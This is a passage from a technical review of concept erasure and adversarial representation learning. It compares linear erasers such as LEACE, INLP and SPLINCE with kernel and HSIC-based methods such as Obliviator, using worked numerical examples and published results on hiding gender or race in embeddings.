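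Sadeghi and colleagues prove that the objective is neither convex nor differentiable, and the example shows why. The encoders g = (0.355, 0.935) and −g both give −0.110. Their midpoint, the zero encoder, gives 0, but a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The objective also jumps from 0 to −0.110 as soon as the encoder moves from zero in the direction g, because a linear predictor can magnify even a tiny z.

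The non-convexity is mild in this case. If θ is the angle between g and the first axis, the objective is

$$0.01+0.09\cos 2\theta-0.08\sin 2\theta ,$$

which has only one minimum in each half-turn. Gradient descent on the angle, with both predictors solved exactly, would find it from almost any starting point. Non-convexity alone therefore doesn't explain why joint training struggles with such problems, and the adversary's lag behind the encoder is at least as plausible a cause.

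### Bounds on utility and leakage

The two ends of the table give the range of possible trade-offs. Suppose gender and income both have variance 1. If the designer picks the encoder that leaks least about gender among those that are best for predicting income, the target predictor's loss is 0.68 and the adversary's is 0.82. If the designer instead requires that the adversary do no better than a constant guess, the target predictor's loss rises to 0.84 and the adversary's to 1.

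Sadeghi and colleagues give formulas for all four bounds, so a designer can find out what erasure will cost before training anything. For white x and a single sensitive attribute, removing all linear information about gender costs

$$\frac{(c_s\cdot c_y)^2}{\lVert c_s\rVert^2}$$

in explained variance of income. In the example, this is 0.24²/0.36 = 0.16. The cost is zero when c_s and c_y are perpendicular. If they are parallel, the target predictor loses everything.

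A designer can also specify the adversary's minimum loss α directly. The algorithm starts at λ = 0.5, computes the best encoder and the adversary's loss, and keeps halving the range of λ until the loss is close enough to α. In the example, a minimum loss of 0.95 corresponds to a λ of about 0.48. The bounds on the loss apply only to linear predictors and to the covariances used to compute the bounds. On test data, the adversary's loss can fall outside these bounds.

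### A curved encoder with a linear adversary

The same 2019 paper, *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, also has a kernel version. "Kernelized" in the title refers to the encoder, which computes z from similarities between x and the training records. The adversary still predicts gender from a weighted sum of the coordinates of z. OptNet-ARL instead uses the kernel in the adversary.

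A more flexible encoder can make a linear adversary's failure less meaningful. With a Gaussian kernel and no two identical records, the encoder can assign any values it likes to the training records. The exact solution on those records then depends only on their labels. With λ near 1, it gives each person the value

$$z_i = y_i-(\text{share of high earners among people of the same gender}),$$

up to scale. Suppose 10% of women and 30% of men are high earners. High-earning women get 0.9 and other women −0.1, while high-earning men get 0.7 and other men −0.3. The average is 0 for each gender, so the linear adversary is reduced to a constant guess. But all four values are different, so an attacker can read off the gender of every person in the training data. The Nyström approximation, which the paper suggests for large datasets, limits this problem by using fewer kernel functions.

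Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, add a penalty on encoder functions that change too sharply. They also replace the adversary's loss with a broader measure of dependence, a simplified form of the kernel measure HSIC:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(z,s)=\sum_j\sum_{\beta}\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_j,\beta(s)\big)^2 .$$

Here β ranges over a large set of transformations of the sensitive attribute. In the artificial example, a coordinate of x is cos(πu/6) plus slight noise, and the corresponding coordinate of s is sin(πu/6), where u is a standard normal variable. The two are uncorrelated, but s² is almost exactly 1 − x². A transformation that squares s therefore detects the relationship, which a linear adversary misses.

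The best encoder again comes from eigenvectors. Let K_y and K_s contain the similarities between people's targets and between their sensitive attributes, let H subtract averages, and factor the similarities between inputs as K_x = LLᵀ. The equation is

$$L^{\top}\big[(1-\lambda)HK_yH-\lambda HK_sH\big]L\,u=\tau\Big(\tfrac1n L^{\top}HL+\gamma I\Big)u ,$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This version maximizes its objective, so positive eigenvalues τ are the useful ones. The paper's rule also counts zero eigenvalues, which would make z as large as possible at λ = 0. Its experiments, however, use 15 coordinates for a target with 16 categories, which matches a count of the positive ones. The full calculation grows with the cube of the number of records, but a random approximation of the kernel reduced the problem to between 100 and 5,000 dimensions.

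Dep transforms s but not z, so it can be zero when z and s are dependent. Sadeghi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that z and the transformed s are approximately jointly normal. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. They support the assumption by arguing that low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are usually close to normal.

This assumption has two problems. First, the result used to support it is about most projections, but optimizing the encoder selects an unusual one. Second, a binary attribute such as gender still has only two values after any transformation, so it cannot be jointly normal with anything. Dep then reduces to a multiple of the squared covariance between z and gender, and the broader measure adds nothing. It would be enough instead for z to be normally distributed with the same covariance matrix in both groups. This is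 possible, but a designer would have to check it.

The paper's experiments fit this reading. On photographs of faces, with four combinations of gender and age as the sensitive attribute, the 2019 method did as well as the new one. The new method did better on census data from Washington and New York, where the task was to predict employment independently of age in years. It covered almost the whole trade-off in Washington but not in New York. Gradient adversaries varied a lot between runs. But on the real datasets, the researchers measured whether predictions of the target differed between groups, not whether an attacker could recover the sensitive attribute.

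They also state that the best objective value on n records approaches the population value at a rate of 1/√n. The proof bounds the sampling error for one fixed encoder, then applies that bound to the best encoder in the class. Because that encoder is chosen using the same records, this step needs a bound that holds for all encoders at once.

### Linear guardedness

Concept erasure methods often drop the target from the problem and try to change the embedding x as little as possible while making gender unpredictable. The usual aim is linear guardedness, which means that for any convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy of logistic regression, no linear predictor of gender has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

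*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, made this definition practical by showing that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when women and men have the same average z. This is equivalent to every coordinate of z having zero covariance with gender.

The proof in one direction takes a single line. For a convex loss ℓ, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. If both groups have the same average z̄, then

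$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(w\cdot z+b,\,s)\big]\;\ge\;\sum_k P(s=k)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\bar z+b,\,k\big).$$

The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the score w·z̄ + b, so the linear predictor is no better than a constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, gender covaries with z, and linear regression can use that to predict gender.

The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy and AUC aren't convex. Suppose z is 0 for every man, −1 for 90% of women and 9 for the other 10%. The average is 0 in both groups, so linear and logistic regression trained to their optimum would give everyone the same score. But the rule "woman if z is below −0.5" is right for every man and 90% of women, which is 95% accuracy if the groups are equal in size. An attacker can find such a rule by searching for a good threshold instead of fitting a regression. More generally, He and colleagues point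 out that equal averages don't make every linear score uninformative under AUC.

### Which direction to remove

Before LEACE, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, had treated erasure as a game between a linear predictor and an encoder that may only delete k directions from the embedding. They solved two cases exactly. In linear regression with a single attribute, the encoder should delete the direction of the covariance c between x and gender:

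$$P=I-\frac{cc^{\top}}{\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

The second case is a family of losses called Rayleigh quotients, which includes partial least squares, a regression method based on covariance. The solution there is to delete the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. (The printed formula for P in this case deletes D − k directions instead of k, where D is the number of coordinates.)

They found no formula for logistic regression. Their method, R-LACE, lets P partially delete directions, which makes the set of permitted encoders convex. It then alternates gradient steps for the predictor and for P, so its adversary is not exactly optimal during training. Convexity doesn't guarantee that these steps converge, since the xy game has the same convex structure and gradient steps on it circle.

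The equivalence behind LEACE makes this relaxation unnecessary for a binary attribute. Deleting c gives both groups the same average, so neither linear nor logistic regression can predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction of its weights and repeats. It can delete more than necessary. Suppose x has two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and c = (0.6, 0). The best regression weights are (0.8, −0.4), which are not a multiple of c because the second coordinate helps to correct the first. Deleting that direction leaves a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂, which is still correlated with gender. INLP then deletes that too, leaving nothing.

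LEACE deletes the same information as P but makes a smaller change. With Σ for the covariance matrix of x and μ for its average, its formula is

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}P_W\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),$$

where P_W projects onto the direction Σ^{−1/2}c. It whitens x, finds the component correlated with gender, converts that component back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a single attribute, the formula simplifies to

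$$r(x)=x-c\;\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}.$$

The covariance between r(x) and gender is c − c = 0. In the example with correlated coordinates, the fraction times c is (x₁ − 0.5x₂, 0), so LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.5x₂, the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂.

| Method | Result | Mean squared change to x | Explained variance of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0.48 |
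| INLP, one round | a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| INLP, two rounds | nothing | 2.00 | 0 |
| Deleting c | (0, x₂) | 1.00 | 0 |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 0.75 | 0 |

LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine transformation (a linear one plus a constant) that achieves linear guardedness. *Free Form LEACE*, a post by EleutherAI, the group that developed LEACE, extends this result to any function of x. The method in EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* changes x even less by also using each person's true gender, but EleutherAI warns that nonlinear predictors may then recover more about gender than before. In the earlier income example, subtracting a different average from each group makes the averages equal, but the exact values can reveal which average was subtracted.

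Ravfogel and colleagues embedded short biographies with the language model BERT. A linear classifier predicted gender from these embeddings with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, just below the 53.5% accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP needed about 100 directions for a similar result and reduced accuracy on profession to 71.9%.

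In a separate test on GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier predicted gender at close to chance after R-LACE, but a kernel classifier and a network with one hidden layer still predicted it with more than 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend passing the cleaned vectors only to linear classifiers. Kernelised erasure methods try to remove this restriction by working in a richer feature space.

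### What the formula proves about new data

LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, but we can estimate how much leakage remains in the population. Suppose x is white with d coordinates and gender is coded as −1 or +1 in equal groups. The estimated covariance with gender has a sampling error of about 1/√n in each coordinate. The designer therefore deletes a slightly wrong direction. If gender's explained variance was R² before erasure, roughly

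$$\frac{R^2\,e}{R^2+e},\qquad e=\frac{d-1}{n},$$

remains afterwards. With 768 coordinates, as in common BERT embeddings, 10,000 records and R² = 0.5, about 0.07 remains. A linear attacker with enough new data could use it. With a million records, the remainder falls to about 0.0008. Linear erasure is therefore much safer when the designer has many more records than coordinates.

### Keeping information about the task

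LEACE minimizes the overall change to x without considering which information later users need. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to retain more task information gave up linear guardedness. It introduces SPLINCE, which keeps the guarantee and also preserves the covariance between the embedding and the target. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) expresses both methods as constraints on a matrix P. LEACE requires Pc_s = 0, and SPLINCE adds

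$$P c_y=c_y .$$

The two constraints are compatible unless c_s and c_y are parallel.

In the first two-dimensional example, with white x, c_s = (0.6, 0) and c_y = (0.4, 0.4), LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). SPLINCE turns it into (x₂, x₂), whose covariance with income is still (0.4, 0.4). Both results contain only x₂, so a linear predictor trained from scratch without a penalty has a loss of 0.84 on either, compared with 0.68 before erasure. In higher dimensions too, if both erasers remove only the direction c_s, an invertible linear map converts one result into the other. The two results therefore give such a predictor the same loss and a nonlinear attacker the same information.

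SPLINCE can therefore help only by making what is left easier for a restricted predictor to use. With a ridge penalty of ρ = 0.5, the target predictor's mean squared error is 0.858 after LEACE and 0.846 after SPLINCE, because the second copy of x₂ allows smaller weights. But a predictor that keeps its old weights of 0.4 and 0.4 does worse after SPLINCE than after LEACE, even though SPLINCE preserves covariance with the target. Its predictions become 0.8x₂ instead of 0.4x₂, and its error is 1.00 instead of 0.84.

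He and colleagues recover some of the lost task signal by changing the requirement. Their task-conditional version of LEACE equalizes the groups' averages only among people with the same target value.

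## Does a kernel adversary protect against every attacker?

LEACE defeats linear predictors trained with a convex loss, but an attacker can train a nonlinear one. A Gaussian kernel adversary is a better stand-in for such an attacker, because with enough data and a small enough penalty it can approximate almost any function of z. For an attribute like gender, if an adversary that searched all functions over the whole population failed, every attacker would fail too. A kernel adversary's failure on a finite dataset is much weaker evidence that other attackers would fail.

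### What a perfect adversary's failure would prove

Under squared error, the best possible prediction of s is the conditional mean E[s|z], the average of s among people with that z. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)-\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[s\mid z]\big),$$

while a constant guess has a loss of Var(s). An unrestricted adversary therefore does no better than a constant only if E[s|z] is the same for every z. With gender coded as 0 or 1, E[s|z] is the probability that a person with representation z is a woman. If that probability never changes, z and s are independent. The argument extends to several categories if the adversary predicts a separate 0-or-1 variable for each.

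A kernel adversary trained with squared error does not protect against every attacker when the attribute is continuous. Let s be a person's age minus the average age. Suppose z is 0 for people of exactly average age and 1 for everyone else, half of whom are 20 years older than average and half 20 years younger. The mean of s is 0 for both values of z, so the best squared-error adversary predicts 0 for everyone. But another attacker can still use z to tell whether a person's age is average.

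Statisticians call the weaker property mean independence, and *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) tests it separately from full independence. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) proves that a squared-error adversary enforces only mean independence. It instead uses two networks that transform both variables to maximise their correlation. In the age example, squaring s would expose the dependence. But both networks are trained by gradient steps, so this adversary again has optimisation error.

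Sadeghi and colleagues also warn that a squared-error adversary may miss some nonlinear dependence. For a binary attribute, this can happen only if something restricts the adversary, and in practice the penalty, the kernel and the amount of data all restrict it.

### Why the penalty matters

Every kernel is a dot product of features, k(z, z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′). For the Gaussian kernel, φ(z) is an infinitely long list of nonlinear functions of z, and kernel ridge regression is ordinary ridge regression on that list.

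Without a penalty, a Gaussian kernel adversary can fit any labels, provided no two people have the same representation. Its training loss is zero even on shuffled labels, so we can't use the loss to tell whether z reveals gender. A very large penalty forces the predictions close to a constant, whatever z contains.

When the bandwidth is so narrow that each representation is similar only to itself, the adversary's loss doesn't depend on what z reveals. The kernel matrix is then the identity, and the adversary reproduces a fraction 1/(1 + nρ) of the difference between each person's label and the average. At nρ = 0.01, the value in OptNet-ARL's experiments with a batch of 100, that fraction is 99% and the loss is almost zero. At nρ = 100, it is 1% and the loss is 0.245, just under the 0.25 of a constant guess.

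In the population, a large penalty does less harm than this suggests. The formula for the linear ridge adversary still applies with φ(z) in place of z, so c now contains each feature's covariance with gender. For any ρ, the minimum of the ridge objective equals Var(s) only if c is zero. So if the adversary does no better than a constant guess, we can conclude that c is zero whatever the penalty, but what we can conclude from a small improvement depends on the penalty. In the earlier example, with men at 0 and women at −1 or +1, ‖c‖² is about 0.022 at a bandwidth of 1. The adversary's improvement on a constant guess cannot exceed ‖c‖²/ρ, so at ρ = 1 the objective stays above 0.228, even though z determines gender exactly.

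### HSIC

As ρ grows, the improvement approaches ‖c‖²/ρ. The quantity ‖c‖² therefore measures what a heavily penalized kernel adversary can detect, and nobody has to choose ρ or fit any weights to compute it. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, extends it by transforming s as well. With features ψ(s) from a second kernel l,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s)=\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi_a(z),\psi_b(s)\big)^2 .$$

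In their eigenvector method, Sadeghi and colleagues used a simplified measure that transformed only s, so they had to assume that the variables were roughly jointly normal. HSIC doesn't need that assumption.

To estimate it, put each person's features in the rows of two matrices, Φ for z and Ψ for s, and let H = I − 11ᵀ/n be the matrix that subtracts averages. The estimated covariances are the entries of ΦᵀHΨ/n. The sum of the squared entries of any matrix M is trace(MMᵀ), and moving a factor from one end of a trace to the other leaves it unchanged, so

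$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Phi^{\top}H\Psi\Psi^{\top}H\Phi\big)=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH).$$

Here K = ΦΦᵀ and L = ΨΨᵀ contain only the similarities k(z_i, z_j) and l(s_i, s_j), so computing the estimate doesn't require the infinite list of features. The estimate is large when people with similar representations also tend to have similar values of s.

In an example with four people, the two men have z = 0 and the two women have z = −1 and z = +1. Gender is coded as 0 or 1, with an ordinary product as its kernel. The measured dependence between z and gender is 0.022 with a Gaussian kernel on z and exactly 0 with a linear kernel.

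HSIC detects every kind of dependence if the kernels are characteristic. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) calls a kernel characteristic if no two different distributions have the same average features. According to *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014), the Gaussian kernel is characteristic at any bandwidth, while the linear kernel is not. For gender, the 0-or-1 coding is enough, because the average of s determines its whole distribution. A continuous attribute such as age needs a characteristic kernel of its own.

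If the kernels on z and s are each characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when z and s are independent. Earlier results also required the combined kernel to be characteristic for pairs (z, s), but *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) showed that this is unnecessary.

### Why linear erasure in kernel space is not enough

Running a linear erasure method on the Gaussian features of an embedding does not protect against every attacker. Equal averages of an embedding's Gaussian features imply independence, but linear erasure makes the averages equal by changing the features themselves. The attacker receives these erased features and can apply another nonlinear function to them.

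The example with women at −1 and +1 shows how. The difference between the women's and men's average features is

$$w=\tfrac12\big(\varphi(-1)+\varphi(1)\big)-\varphi(0).$$

Deleting the direction w makes this difference zero, so the men's features move to the midpoint between the two groups of women. Along the line through the three points, the men are now at 0 and the women at about −0.66 and +0.66. This is the original problem on a smaller scale, and an attacker can solve it by squaring the new coordinate.

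In the general case too, deleting one direction can make at most one pair of different representations coincide, because the Gaussian features of different points are linearly independent. All the other representations stay distinct, so an attacker can in principle still infer from them whatever it could before.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested such a method on word vectors, from which classifiers originally predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. They ran the R-LACE game on approximate kernel features and deleted one direction. They then trained a network to produce ordinary word vectors whose features matched the erased ones. Attackers predicted gender from these vectors with the following average accuracies:

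| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Same type of kernel, different settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

Protection was unreliable even against the same kernel, since accuracy varied widely between settings. The network also reached 97% accuracy after erasure with a linear kernel, so the nonlinear kernels gave no extra protection against it, and neither did combining several kernels. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that no single kernel they tried fully captured gender.

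*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces a related method called kSAL, which deletes the kernel features that covary most with the attribute. After kSAL deleted two directions from word vectors, a Gaussian kernel classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 95.7% to 50.2%. But this classifier was linear in the erased features, so the result doesn't rule out that an attacker could recover gender by transforming them again. Shao and colleagues describe the protection as limited to a specific class of classifiers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) makes that limit explicit by defining guardedness relative to a chosen family of predictors.

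### Obliviator

In March 2026, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti presented Obliviator in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. It applies the kernel to the encoder's output z rather than to the original embedding x. An HSIC of zero would then mean that z is independent of s, so no attacker could use z to learn about s, but the best encoder no longer has a formula.

Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps. It begins by training a small network by gradient descent to minimize

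$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s)-\tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x)-\tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x_i)-\tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,y),$$

where x_i is the input to the current round and the τ values are weights. The subtracted terms reward the network for keeping information about the original embedding, the round's input and the target. The unsupervised version leaves out the target.

An eigenvector calculation then finds, among the functions of z that have no covariance with s, those that covary most with x, x_i and y. These functions become the input to the next round and are meant to make useful information easier for the next network to keep. On its own, the eigenvector step would protect no better than kSAL, so the nonlinear protection must come from the HSIC penalty.

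The main experiments used BERT embeddings of short biographies and two sets of tweets. The aim was to hide gender in the biographies while keeping profession, and to hide race in the tweets while keeping either sentiment or mentions of other users.

For each representation, Akbari and colleagues trained ten attackers and reported the highest accuracy. Seven were support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, and three were networks with two hidden layers.

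Obliviator brought the attackers close to the majority rate in every setting. The competitors included INLP, kSAL and an adversarial method called AdS. They also included FaRM and its kernel version KRaM, two rate-distortion methods, which spread out the representations within each group according to how many bits it takes to store them. The best competitor still left the following gaps above the majority rate:

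| Dataset | Fine-tuned BERT, target labels used | Unmodified BERT, no target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mentions | 12 points | 12 points |
| Tweets, sentiment | 13 points | 9 points |
| Biographies | 14 points | 8 points |

Random forests and a network with five hidden layers did no better against Obliviator than the original ten attackers. The network's accuracy on its training data also fell to nearly the majority rate. This is stronger evidence of removal than a low test score, because a flexible network can usually memorize its training examples unless the groups overlap closely. But when one group is larger, accuracy can stay at the majority rate despite leakage, and 63% of the tweets in the sentiment data belong to one group.

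The researchers also found a case where network attackers failed even though the information was still in the representation, in a form that was hard for a network to learn from. They trained an encoder with four hidden layers on the biographies, without Obliviator's rounds. Network attackers scored at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80% accuracy. When the researchers used the eigenvector step to reduce the number of dimensions, the networks reached a similar accuracy.

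### Reconstruction plus HSIC

Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler method in October 2026. An encoder turns x into z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the true value of s. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(z, s). Since the decoder receives the person's gender as an input, the encoder doesn't have to store it in z.

Their reason for using reconstruction comes from information theory. If z is a function of x and independent of s, then

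$$I(x;z)=H(x\mid s)-H(x\mid z,s),$$

where I is mutual information and H is the uncertainty that remains about x given the variables after the bar. The data fix the first term. The most informative independent representation is therefore the one from which a decoder that knows s can best reconstruct x. If reconstruction is perfect, the last term is zero, and no other function of x that is independent of s can retain more.

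Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and independence are sufficient for what they call perfect nonlinear guardedness, which means that z is independent of s and keeps as much other information as possible. Because the theorem assumes independence, it adds only a guarantee about the information that z keeps. They state that their training procedure is not guaranteed to reach either condition.

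The theorem also assumes that a one-to-one function produces x from s and a hidden variable independent of s, which would mean that x determines s exactly. This is nearly true of gender in the biographies, where attackers reach 99.4% on unmodified BERT embeddings, but it looks doubtful for race in the mention data, where they reach about 80%. The optimality argument above doesn't depend on this assumption, but interpreting z as everything except gender does. In a simulation where the hidden variable increasingly depended on s, the method still hid s but gradually lost the part of the hidden variable that depended on s.

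On the BERT biographies, the best attacker predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority gender. Profession accuracy was about 74%. At a similar level of gender leakage, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. Simai and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and reported the best of five runs for each method, but these choices alone are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 13 points.

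The advantage may come from how the two methods preserve information. Obliviator rewards a high HSIC between z and x, which favors the information that the chosen kernel detects most easily, whereas reconstruction rewards any information that helps to recover x. The advantage also appeared with embeddings from GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama, although attackers still reached about 63% on gender with Llama.

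Other attackers revealed more leakage in the mention data. A nearest-neighbor classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy and a Gaussian support vector machine with 56.0%, compared with 52.9% for the network attacker and 50.1% for chance.

### A small HSIC can hide a large leak

An HSIC of zero rules out every attacker, but a small positive value does not limit how well an attacker can do. Dividing the representation in the running example by ten puts men at 0 and women at −0.1 or +0.1. With a bandwidth of 1, HSIC falls by a factor of nearly 5,000, from 0.022 to 0.0000046, although an attacker can still identify every woman from z. Narrowing the bandwidth to 0.1 restores the original value. Because HSIC depends on the bandwidths, *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019) writes them as subscripts, λ and μ.

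Both Obliviator and the reconstruction method scale each representation to a standard length, which prevents an encoder from lowering HSIC by shrinking all the representations. They also use the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the typical distance between two representations. This bandwidth adapts to the overall scale, but it is too wide when the differences that reveal gender are tiny and the unrelated ones are large. The narrow kernel may have reached 80% against the four-layer encoder by using such tiny differences.

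A narrower bandwidth would detect such a leak, but it also makes HSIC more sensitive to chance patterns. In Obliviator's tests, narrower kernels led to more aggressive erasure, which Obliviator attributes to spurious dependence. Results were otherwise similar over a broad range of bandwidths.

Sample size sets another limit. Even when z and s are independent, the estimate trace(KHLH)/n² is positive, with an average of about

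$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)\,(1-\bar k)}{n},$$

where k̄ is the average similarity between two random people and s is coded as a number. In the original example, the true HSIC exceeds this chance level with only four people. After the encoder divides z by ten, it takes about 270 people at the same bandwidth. A leak that produces one tenth of the difference in average features needs roughly 100 times as much data, because HSIC depends on the square of that difference.

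Simai and colleagues ran permutation tests with HSIC on data not used for training. At each sample size they took 20 separate samples and counted how often the test rejected independence at the 5% level:

| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT, either dataset | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After erasure, mentions | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| After erasure, sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

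If z were independent of race, the test would reject independence about one time in 20 at any sample size. With 1,000 tweets there was no evidence of leakage, but the results for 5,000 show that some remained. Erasure still made the leak much smaller, reducing HSIC on the new data by a factor of at least 84 for mentions and 67 for sentiment.

The exact kernel also takes a lot of memory and computation on large datasets, because K has n² entries. Both methods therefore use random Fourier features, which replace the infinite list φ(z) with a finite number of waves, cos(t·z) and sin(t·z), at random frequencies t. Obliviator uses between 1,500 and 6,000 of these features, and the reconstruction method uses 16,384. A fixed, finite set of waves is not characteristic, because different distributions can have the same average for every wave, but the practical effect seems small. When Simai and colleagues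 compared the approximation with exact kernels at the same batch size, the difference between task accuracy and leakage changed by at most 1.9 points. Akbari and colleagues got better results from approximate features on the full dataset than from exact kernels on small batches.

Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, use averages of the same waves without an adversary. They train the encoder so that each group's averages match those of a standard normal distribution. With normally distributed frequencies, their distance measure is the same as the maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel, so it has the same strength at zero and weakness near zero.

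### The encoder can still fail

Computing HSIC by formula removes the adversary's optimisation error, but gradient descent still has to train the encoder on a non-convex objective. Akbari and colleagues tried to erase gender with a single encoder and no further rounds. The attackers' accuracy fell at first, then leveled off and oscillated above chance, with one hidden layer and with four. Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

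The reconstruction method's results also depend on how long training runs. Attackers predicted gender with 60.4% accuracy after 200 passes through the biographies and 54.7% after 500. Profession accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3% over the same period.

This failure is easier to notice than a weak adversary. If an encoder stops improving while HSIC is well above its chance level, the designer can see that dependence remains, whereas the high loss of a gradient adversary that lags behind the encoder can be mistaken for successful removal. However, the reliability of the HSIC check depends on the kernel bandwidth and the sample.

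The sample must also resemble the population in which attackers will operate. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of positive tweets labeled as African-American English from 50% to 80%, with the opposite change for negative tweets. When they erased race until attackers could predict it with only 55% accuracy, sentiment accuracy was 74.5% in the balanced sample but 57.8% in the most skewed one. They attribute the loss to a biased estimate of HSIC. The loss also has a simpler cause. In the most skewed sample, anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can guess its race label correctly 80% of the time, so hiding race means hiding much of the sentiment.

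The opposite mismatch is worse for privacy. An encoder fitted to the balanced sample can keep sentiment because sentiment is unrelated to race in that sample. If the encoder is then used on a population with the 80% skew, an attacker can guess race from predicted sentiment. An attacker who predicts sentiment with 74.5% accuracy would guess race correctly about 65% of the time, assuming the prediction errors are unrelated to race.

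## Do optimal adversaries leave less information behind in experiments?

An optimal adversary has no optimisation error, so in principle a later attacker should find less information in a representation trained against one. The direct tests date from 2017 to 2023, and in each case the researchers were testing their own method. Optimal adversaries made training steadier in several of these tests. The evidence that they left less information behind is weaker, and some of it depends on how the researchers measured leakage.

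### OptNet-ARL on income and credit data

Sadeghi and colleagues compared OptNet-ARL, which solves for a kernel ridge adversary on every batch, with two gradient methods that used small neural networks as adversaries. One used ordinary gradient descent-ascent and the other used extragradient steps.

The encoders were small too. On the Adult data, the encoder had hidden layers of four and two units, and the attackers were new networks of the same size. The other dataset was German, a set of 1,000 credit records with age as the sensitive attribute, where the attackers were logistic regressions. Each method ran with five random seeds, and the ± figures are standard deviations:

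| | Adult: income | Adult: attacker on gender | German: credit | German: attacker on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | | 67.4% | | 81% |
| Original data | 85.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Gradient descent-ascent | 83.61 ± 0.38% | 67.08 ± 0.48% | 76.53 ± 1.07% | 87.13 ± 5.70% |
| Extragradient | 83.66 ± 0.26% | 66.98 ± 0.49% | 75.60 ± 1.68% | 86.80 ± 4.05% |
| OptNet-ARL | 83.81 ± 0.23% | 67.38 ± 0.00% | 76.67 ± 2.21% | 80.13 ± 1.48% |

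The Adult scores don't show that OptNet-ARL leaks less. The paper counts any distance from the majority rate as leakage, even when the attacker's accuracy is below that rate, which makes the gradient methods look slightly worse. But those attackers did no better than always guessing the majority class, and a difference of 0.3 points is within the sampling error of a test set of about 15,000 people.

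OptNet-ARL's spread of zero almost certainly means that its attackers guessed "man" for everyone in every run. They would have done the same if they had seen the income labels themselves, because men make up 85% of the high earners and 62% of the low earners. Guessing "woman" for every low earner would give a balanced accuracy of about 60%. (The paper gives the correlation between income and gender as 0.03 and expects erasure to cost almost nothing. But about 31% of men and 11% of women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, which implies a correlation of about 0.22.)

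On German, the difference is large enough to matter. Attackers predicted age as accurately from the gradient-trained representations as from the original data, but did no better than the majority rate against OptNet-ARL. The gradient runs varied so much, though, that a t-test allowing for unequal spreads gives a p-value of only about 0.05. (The paper calls its figures medians, but all six German scores are multiples of 1/1,500, as averages over five runs on 300 test records would be.)

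The same research group had also reported a very different score for gradient training on German. The 2019 paper on the spectral method by Sadeghi and colleagues lists an attacker accuracy of 80.2% for the gradient method of Xie and colleagues, which the 2021 paper also cites as its gradient baseline. Scores for this method vary even more on Adult. The 2019 paper gives 67.7%, while Sinigaglia and colleagues give 88.8%, which is higher than the 85.0% that Sadeghi and colleagues report for the original data. A single score for the gradient method is a poor benchmark because attackers and set-ups differ between papers.

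The size of the representation may have differed too. The OptNet-ARL paper's text lists 50 coordinates for the baselines, but its table of architectures lists one, the same as for OptNet-ARL. This could matter a lot on the German dataset, because a logistic regression on one coordinate can only apply a threshold to it, while one on 50 can combine many weakly informative coordinates.

### Photographs and a toy problem

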